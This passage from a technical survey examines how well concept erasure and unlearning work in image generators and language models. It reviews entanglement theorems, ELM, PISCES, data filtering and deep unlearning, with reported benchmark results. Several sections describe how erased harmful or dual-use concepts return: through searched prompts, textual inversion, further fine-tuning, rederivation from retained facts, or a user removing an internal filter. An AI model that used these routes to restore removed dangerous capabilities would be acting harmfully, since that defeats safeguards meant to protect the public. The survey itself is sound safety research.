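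Five further targets help separate the two explanations, because nearly all of their neighbours are kinds of the target, such as cobras for snakes and sedans for cars. As κ rose from 0.37 for snakes to 0.83 for cars, the share of neighbours that STEREO kept fell only from 25.1% to 16.0%. κ may therefore have some effect of its own, but much of the steep fall in the main experiment could come from counting kinds of the target as neighbours.

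Donkeys and zebras are real collateral damage, since STEREO visibly harmed both when it erased horses. Both also overlap with horses, with donkeys covering 41% of the horse samples and zebras 30%. If we count only the neighbours that aren't horses, κ is between 0.41 and 0.81. By the theorem's formula, the average movement in the earlier example would then be at least 2.2 instead of 4.4.

But the smoothness assumption does not imply that donkeys must move. Suppose one prompt always produces a horse and another produces a donkey and never a horse. Their probabilities of producing a horse differ by 1, so their vectors must be at least 1/L apart, or about 5.7 in the example. The donkey prompt already meets the standard for robust erasure, because it never produces a horse. The proof concludes that donkeys move only by assuming that the movement spreads continuously from the horse region into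 the border that the researchers added around it. An edit might well have this effect, but it need not. The model also receives the word "donkey", which an edit could use to treat the two prompts differently.

### Edits that depend on the input

*SCOPE* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a related theorem for classifiers, not image generators. (This is a different group from the one that found prototypes of violence.) The theorem covers edits that apply the same linear map to every input, such as projecting out a direction. Several classes count as deleted when no linear classifier can tell them apart better than chance. Deleting them requires removing certain directions, which the classifier being edited may also use to recognise the classes it should keep.

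In a simple case with one removed direction, suppose that the classifier recognises a kept class by a vector w, at an angle θ to that direction. With suitably scaled inputs, the damage to that class is at least

cos²θ × ‖w‖²

The damage is zero when the two are at right angles and half its maximum when they are at 45 degrees. Cai and colleagues report that this limit predicted the damage in five benchmarks of objects, faces and voices.

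They avoid the limit by adding a gate, g, which decides how strongly to edit each input:

new signal = z − g(z)Pz

Here z is the original signal and Pz is the part of z along the removed directions. If g is 1 for the classes to delete and 0 for everything else, the edit deletes those classes completely and leaves the others unharmed. The limit therefore comes from applying the same removal to every input.

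However, the gate has to recognise the classes. In an image generator, it would have to distinguish horses from donkeys and also treat a jockey at a racetrack as a probable sign of a horse. It would be a kind of filter inside the model, and users with their own copy of the model could remove it.

Overlap seems to make collateral damage worse, though not inevitable. The best evidence comes from small language models. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on the same copy of Wikipedia. For part of the training, they sent updates from biology articles to a small set of weights and trained the models on other topics without those weights. The longer they did this, the more the models separated biology from everything else.

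They then made each model unlearn biology with three methods. With two of the methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other topics as the least separated one at the same level of forgetting. With the third, the least separated model lost only 1.3 times as much as the most separated ones, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers point out that their training may have changed other things besides the overlap. But this is a much cleaner test than comparing dogs with castles, because all six models had the same data and unlearning methods.

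Perfect erasure loses information even without overlap, but it needn't harm other concepts. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) assumes that no two values of a concept ever share a representation. If X is the original representation and A is the concept, the information that can remain after perfect erasure is at most H(X|A), the uncertainty about X for someone who already knows A. Suppose there are eight equally likely representations and half of them show a horse. Identifying one takes three bits, one of which encodes whether there is a horse. At most two bits can remain, so the only unavoidable loss is the horse bit. Whether an eraser can keep both of the other bits depends on the data.

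### Combinations inside their parts

Every picture of a child drinking wine is also a picture of a child, so the activation region for the combination lies entirely inside the region for "child", and κ is 1. The same is true of "red car" and "car", or of any compound whose base remains visible. Taken literally, the theorem predicts that erasing such compounds causes the greatest possible disturbance, and these are the concepts that developers most want to remove without harming their parts.

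The edit need not damage "child" in general, because the only prompts that have to change are those that combine a child with wine, which the edit is meant to change. If they made up 1% of all prompts for children, moving them by 5.46 would add only about 0.05 to the average movement. The theorem gives a much larger number because its assumption about prompts fails badly when one concept lies inside another.

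COGFD and domain manifold unlearning, which both kept the parts largely intact, don't contradict the theorem either. Robust erasure requires a low probability for every prompt, including prompts designed to bring the target back. The tests of these two methods used ordinary prompts for the target, so we don't know ε. If even one prompt still reliably produces the combination, ε is close to 1 and the formula requires almost no disturbance.

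We also have no direct test of the theorem on harmful combinations. Wang and colleagues used only everyday objects and say that harmful content, styles and individual people remain untested.

### Rebuilding a combination from its parts

A simpler argument against clean removal doesn't depend on overlap at all. Suppose that, after an erasure:

1. the model can still draw a child;
2. it can still draw a person drinking wine;
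3. it can still join these two in one picture when a prompt asks for it.

Then it can draw a child drinking wine. To remove the combination, an engineer must make at least one of these statements false.

Nie and colleagues give this reason for erasing combinations rather than just making a model forget its training pictures. A model that has unlearned "Superman", they write, may still be able to draw someone very like him by combining "male", "blue tights" and "red cape". The tiger example from Shumailov and colleagues has the same structure.

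We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose that the model succeeds with each of two parts 95% of the time and joins them with probability j. If these are independent, it produces the combination with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × j ≈ 0.90j

To bring this down to 1% without harming either part, the engineer has to reduce j to about 1.1%, which means the model must almost completely lose the ability to join the two parts.

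The argument is only as strong as the third statement, though, and models don't combine all concepts equally well, as the red "yellow strawberry" showed. Removing a single combination should also be easier if the model has memorised each one, as CLIP seems to have done with colours and shapes, than if it follows a general rule. An exception to a rule is possible, but it must cover every way of describing the combination without affecting similar ones, such as a child drinking grape juice.

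As with the tiger, the argument guarantees only a plain version of the combination, without its residual. A man in blue tights and a red cape may not pass for Superman, but a child drinking wine has almost no residual, so the plain version is nearly the same as the full concept.

Some theorems are more optimistic because their assumptions exclude this problem. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that an erased concept can't reappear in a prompt that mentions several concepts, provided that the concepts are independent. That assumption might hold for "dog" and "Van Gogh style", but a combination isn't independent of its parts. *TRACE* (Carter, 2025) gives a limit on how much an edit can change the pictures, but only for prompts with no words related to the target, so neither theorem covers unicorns and horses.

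### Concepts that return after further training

Even a successful erasure may not last. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. With ESD, the share of pictures in which a detector recognised the erased celebrities rose from 14% to 95%. With EraseDiff, it rose from 0% to 69%, and with MACE from 4% to 39%. With UCE, it rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%.

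The researchers chose the new pictures at random, as a developer might when improving a model for ordinary use, and weren't trying to recover the celebrities. Some erased objects even reappeared when the prompt didn't ask for them. In one case, the prompt asked for an aeroplane and the model drew a car, which was one of the erased objects.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear model. Erasure changes the weights in one set of directions, and later training changes them in another. If the two sets overlap at all, some of the erased concept must return. Real networks are more complicated, and the result for UCE shows that the return can be negligible. But a negligible return doesn't mean the concept is gone, since textual inversion usually brought the target back in tests by Lu and colleagues.

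### What an engineer can still do

One reply to the rebuilding argument is to block the joining of the concepts, as COGFD does. Neither the entanglement theorem nor the rebuilding argument rules this out, but it needs a harder test than anyone has yet given it. Researchers would have to search for prompts that bring the combination back and check similar but harmless scenes, such as an adult drinking wine or a child drinking juice.

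Training could make it easier to block the joining of a base and a modifier. Results from Wybitul and colleagues suggest that a developer who knows in advance what to remove can keep it separate from the start. But they separated a whole field of knowledge. A combination has no content of its own to separate, because everything in it also belongs to scenes the developer wants to keep.

Another reply is to *give up a part*. Thorn, for example, recommends that developers not train one model on both sexual content and pictures of children. This makes one of the first two statements false, so it doesn't matter how well the model combines concepts, but the model also lacks the missing concept for all other uses.

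The remaining choice is to *accept partial removal*. Wang and colleagues recommend judging methods by how well they trade erasure against preservation, and estimating κ first to see which targets will be difficult. Under their strict definition of erasure, a single prompt that reliably produces the target is a complete failure, even if an expert would need a week to find it, so partial removal may work better in practice than the definition suggests. Making the prompt hard to find may be enough for a copyrighted character, but it isn't for abusive images, because one person who finds the prompt can keep using it and share it.

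## Removing concepts from language models

An image model has to encode what Superman looks like, but a language model also encodes where he was born, who his friends are and how his stories end. Erasing such a concept from a language model means removing a body of knowledge, and it isn't obvious what its base and modifier would be. For a fictional world, the base might be an ordinary story of the same kind, and for dangerous expertise, the general science behind it.

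### Harry Potter with the names changed

Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used much the same idea in *Who's Harry Potter?*, an early attempt to make Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. They rejected the obvious method of training the model to make each next word in the books less likely. Where Harry introduces himself, this would mostly damage the model's ability to predict what follows "my name is". And if training made Ron less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model would probably just answer Hermione instead.

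They wanted the model to make the predictions it would have made if it had never been trained on the books. To estimate these, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions from the books, with a generic replacement for each. For example, "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". They substituted the replacements into passages from the books, ran those passages through the model and recorded its predictions. Then they trained the model to make the same predictions on the original passages, so that it would continue "Harry Potter studies" with something an ordinary boy might study.

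This left some traces of the books, so they also trained a copy of the model further on the books. If the copy finds a word more likely, the word is probably specific to them. The score they aimed for, for each possible next word, was

new score = g − 5 × max(c − g, 0)

where g is the original model's score for the word in the rewritten passage and c is the copy's score for it in the original passage.

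The method in effect uses a base as the anchor, since Jon at Mystic Academy is roughly Harry Potter without the details that identify him. Eldan and Russinovich say they aim to make the model forget the link between Harry Potter and magic, not the name itself.

The model's score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and its scores on seven general tests fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. The model still revealed knowledge of the books in a few cases. For example, when asked for famous fictional schools, it listed Hogwarts but credited it to a "Harry Hex" series.

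The familiarity score was misleading. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* that the score is higher for text full of terms from the books, which the training taught the model to avoid. When they asked short trivia questions about Harry Potter, the edited model did slightly better than the original. Classifiers trained on the edited model's internal signals also found the answers to easy questions as well as they could with the original model. The edited model seems to have stopped using the books' vocabulary while keeping many of the facts.

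Lynch and colleagues also found that the edited model had become less familiar with English mythology. The edit may have damaged a base that Harry Potter shares with older stories about magic, or the loss may come from overlap between similar subjects.

### Writing like a novice

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) describes Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which uses the model itself to classify whether a text belongs to a concept, instead of using a dictionary of replacements. If a passage becomes more likely after a prefix such as "written by an expert in this field", the model has in effect classified it as expert writing.

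The method compares this prefix with one that describes a novice. For each next word, given the text so far, the edited model should match

new P(word) ∝ P(word) × [P(word | novice) / P(word | expert)]^η

where η sets the strength. A word that an expert is twice as likely to use has its probability halved if η is 1, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The researchers settled on an η of 500. By the formula, a word that is only 1% less likely from a novice then keeps about 0.7% of its weight, because 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007. They suspect that the change is sometimes too aggressive, since the edited models can produce fluent text that makes little sense.

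Training adjusts a few early layers to match these probabilities on text about the target. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions the same on text it should retain, and a third helps smaller models write fluently about the erased subject.

The main tests used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects. Guessing would score 25% on either. The percentages of correct answers before and after erasure are:

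| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.4 → 33.7 | 54.8 → 28.2 | 77.7 → 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 |

These models are no longer new, but the larger two started with high scores. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 78% and 86% on the same biology questions for four newer open models.

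ELM also did better than Eldan and Russinovich's earlier method at unlearning Harry Potter. It reduced Llama 2's score on four-choice questions about the books from 66.4% to 38.3%, while their model scored 58.6%.

Gandikota and colleagues report slightly lower scores on related harmless subjects and list this as a limitation. When they left out the training term that protects other text, Zephyr's MMLU score fell to 23.6%, no better than guessing. The model therefore keeps its general science because the training protects it, so, as with COGFD, successful unlearning is weak evidence that the model stored the target separately.

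The erased knowledge can also return. After further training on the text used for erasure, Zephyr's biology score rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, still well below the original 64.4%. Some of the knowledge may have remained in the model after erasure, and the new training may have retaught some of what was lost.

### Editing the features of one concept

PISCES tries to find the target in the model's weights before changing them. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, work on the feed-forward layers, which seem to store many of a model's facts. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of vectors stored in its weights:

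output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The text determines the a's, and the v's stay fixed. PISCES edits the v's in three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder (a network that splits signals into simpler features) supplies a list of features. The program picks those that most strongly raise or lower the probability of words connected with the target, and a person checks the choice.
2. The autoencoder breaks each stored vector into these features. The program selects the vectors in which a target feature is strong.
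3. It sets the target features in those vectors to a negative value, rebuilds the vectors from all their features and puts them back into the model.

The researchers erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns and uranium, from two models. They then asked questions about the target and about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. They also trained each edited model on text about the target that did not contain the answers. In the table, each score is a percentage of the original model's, with Gemma 2 2B first and Llama 3.1 8B second:

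| Method | Target | Similar subjects | MMLU | Target after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 56.9 / 92.8 | 52.1 / 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 / 73.6 | 40.1 / 77.2 | 57.0 / 80.7 | 79.5 / 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 89.3 / 98.2 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 99.3 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 97.2 / 99.4 | 51.5 / 65.4 |

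MEMIT and AlphaEdit change individual facts. RMU trains the model to replace its internal signals for the target with random ones.

With ELM, Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score but only 71% of its score on similar subjects, so a general exam can miss much of the damage. PISCES did less damage than ELM to similar subjects on both models, but its lead over RMU on Llama is within the margin of error. Its clearest advantage on Llama is in the last column, which shows how much of the original score the model recovered after extra training. The training text left out the answers, so a model that recovers them must have kept much of the knowledge. With PISCES, Llama still recovered 65% of its original score, which is a lot for a concept that was meant to be erased.

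PISCES comes closest to removing a modifier and leaving the base. In assessing the features chosen for "baseball", Gur-Arieh and colleagues counted a feature for sports in general as a poor match. If the features are accurate, deleting only those specific to baseball should leave the model's knowledge of sport intact. But a feature that seems specific to baseball may have absorbed some general information about sport, and scores on similar subjects did fall by 12% to 16%. The method worked best when the autoencoder had clear features for the concept, as it did for golf. It did worse on uranium, for which no clear features turned up.

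### Dangerous expertise and the science around it

A language model might store a dangerous specialism as general science plus a harmful application. If so, an engineer could remove the application and keep the science. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tested a method based on nearly the same assumption. The method uses pairs of questions from the same field, one about a harmful use and one about legitimate work.

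The program records a layer's input signals for the legitimate questions and finds the main directions that these signals occupy. If the columns of V are those directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, it changes the layer's weights W to

W′ = W + ΔW(I − VVᵀ)

where ΔW is the change that training would like to make and I is the matrix that leaves every vector as it was. For a signal h that lies entirely along the protected directions, (I − VVᵀ)h = 0, so the layer treats h exactly as before. Tu and colleagues protected "bird" in much the same way when they erased particular birds.

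In the layers that Ronchetti edited, 95% of the signals' energy (their average squared length) lay in only about 8% of the available dimensions. This leaves plenty of room for a change that removes the harmful use but keeps the science.

The edit mainly taught the models to refuse. Qwen3.5 4B's compliance with harmful requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and it still accepted all the legitimate ones. But its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. On Granite 4.2 3B, the same method reduced the WMDP score from 38.4% to 28.1%, but it also reduced the MMLU score from 52.4% to 32.3%. In every case where dangerous knowledge fell substantially, general knowledge fell too. The test of legitimate requests measured only whether the model complied, so it couldn't detect a decline in the quality of the answers.

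That seems to count against the idea of a removable application, but the method may have edited the wrong layers. It changed only some of the attention weights in the last quarter of each network, whereas ELM worked best on early layers. ELM also reduced Qwen2.5's cybersecurity score to 27.1% while lowering its MMLU score by 2.4 points, so the two scores don't have to fall together.

*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) measured damage within a topic separately from damage to other topics. It sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made models unlearn 50 passages at a time. When Llama 3.1 8B unlearned passages by gradient ascent, its accuracy fell by 9.3 points on questions about the erased passages, 3.6 points on other passages from the same topic and 2.9 points on passages from different topics.

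The small gap between the last two figures suggests that most of the damage was general. If a shared base had caused it, the damage to the other topics should have been much smaller. But gradient ascent is a crude method that does nothing to protect other knowledge. When Su and colleagues measured how well the models predicted each passage, two gentler methods did far less damage, although they still harmed the erased topic more than the others.

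As with image models, the damage to related knowledge depends heavily on the method. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) compares ways of making a Llama model forget the Challenger disaster. Two of them, GradDiff and JensUn++, left the model unable to answer the questions about the disaster. Its score on the most closely related questions it was meant to still answer fell from 44% to 8% with GradDiff, but only to 32% with JensUn++.

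### Leaving a field out of the training data

A developer can also stop a model from learning the field in the first place. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models that knew biology but not medicine. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because the models they could train were too small to have dangerous abilities. Biology and medicine are also a good test case for a base and an application, since much of medicine is biology applied to patients.

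They trained a classifier to label each *token* (a word or part of a word) as medical or not. In one version of the method, the model still reads the medical tokens but never learns to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them, so the model doesn't read them either. Labelling whole documents would be simpler, but it could miss a few medical sentences in a document about something else, and a model can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

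With filtering, the largest models (1.8 billion parameters) scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Their written answers to medical questions were correct about a tenth as often as those of the unfiltered model.

The researchers also estimated that when a placeholder hid the medical tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computing power by a factor of about 30. Both effects grew with the size of the model. Stricter filtering also made the models worse at predicting biology papers, but for the same effect on medicine, filtering tokens harmed biology predictions less than filtering documents.

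Unlike ELM, this method doesn't have to separate medicine from biology inside a trained model. Its success shows that a model can learn biology without learning medicine. But because the filtered models never learned medicine, they aren't evidence that an ordinary model stores it as biology plus something else.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered dual-use biology itself from the training data, removing whole documents. General ability was unaffected, and the models still did poorly on tests of dangerous biology after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens meant to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford likewise found that token filtering was ten times as resistant to such training as a leading unlearning method. Filtering leaves no stored knowledge to recover, and neither does the separation of training data that Thorn recommends.

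Filtering can still fail if someone has the excluded data and trains the model on it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the preferred safeguard for models trained on genomes and proteins, whose developers have left out certain viral data. In one earlier test, further training on the excluded data improved some of a model's dual-use abilities. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that people have already downloaded.

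### Working out what a model has forgotten

The modifier in an image experiment is often something visible, such as a colour. A model that has completely lost red can't work out what red looks like from the facts it still has. But a harmful application may be more like a conclusion, which a capable model could reach again from the science it kept. The rebuilding argument would then apply to reasoning too, with the model rebuilding the application from facts instead of rebuilding a picture from its parts.

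*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a stricter standard for this reason. Under *deep unlearning*, a model has forgotten a fact only if nobody could deduce it from the facts the model retains. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the entanglement theorem, apply the idea to Harry Potter in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. A model may forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retain the fact that Arthur is the father of both, which implies that they are siblings.

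The researchers search the model for chains of facts that support the target. Removing any one fact from a chain breaks it. Suppose the model also stores the fact that Molly is the mother of both children. The two chains now contain four facts, but an engineer only has to remove one fact about Arthur and one about Molly. The program looks for the set of facts that breaks every chain with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty for removing a fact rises with the model's confidence in it.

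They tested this on the 100 facts with the most supporting chains. The table gives the results for one unlearning method, with Qwen3.5 27B first and Gemma 4 31B second. The first score measures how far unlearning weakened the chains, and the second is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answers stayed the same:

| What the model unlearns | Chains weakened | Nearby facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|
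| The target | 0.56 / 0.39 | 0.95 / 0.93 |
| The target and all supporting facts | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.20 |
| The target and the cheapest set of facts | 0.88 / 0.58 | 0.89 / 0.84 |

Removing everything that supports the target does a lot of damage. With two other methods, Gemma's scores for nearby facts and for reasoning fell to zero. Removing only the minimal set is a better compromise, but on Gemma it leaves many of the chains usable.

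Unlearning the target alone also weakens the chains of supporting facts, although the training never mentions those facts. This looks like the collateral damage in image models, except that here it helps the engineer. The scores measure only the effect on the supporting facts, so they don't show how often the model would combine them to recover the target.

Family relations are an easy case, because a chain needs only a few facts and the program can list most of the chains. Even so, the average score for weakening the chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. A scientific conclusion may follow from many more chains, and those chains may include facts that every student of the field needs. In that case, an engineer can't break the chains without removing some of the base.

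Unlearning is also harder in models that reason in writing before they answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU could remove a final answer but leave clues to it in the written reasoning. Unlearning also tended to make the models worse at reasoning. Deliberately weakening a model's reasoning could stop it from rederiving what it had lost, but would also harm its other uses.

A model can't rederive all expertise, though. Many results in practical science have to come from observation or experiment, as does the fact that some pet birds talk. If a harmful application needs such results, removing them from a model could help prevent that application even if the model reasons very well. How much it would help probably varies by field.

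The medical models evidently couldn't work out the missing medicine from the biology they retained, since they scored around chance on the medical exams. But models with 1.8 billion parameters reason poorly. A much stronger model with the same gap in its training, and time to think, might get many of the questions right.
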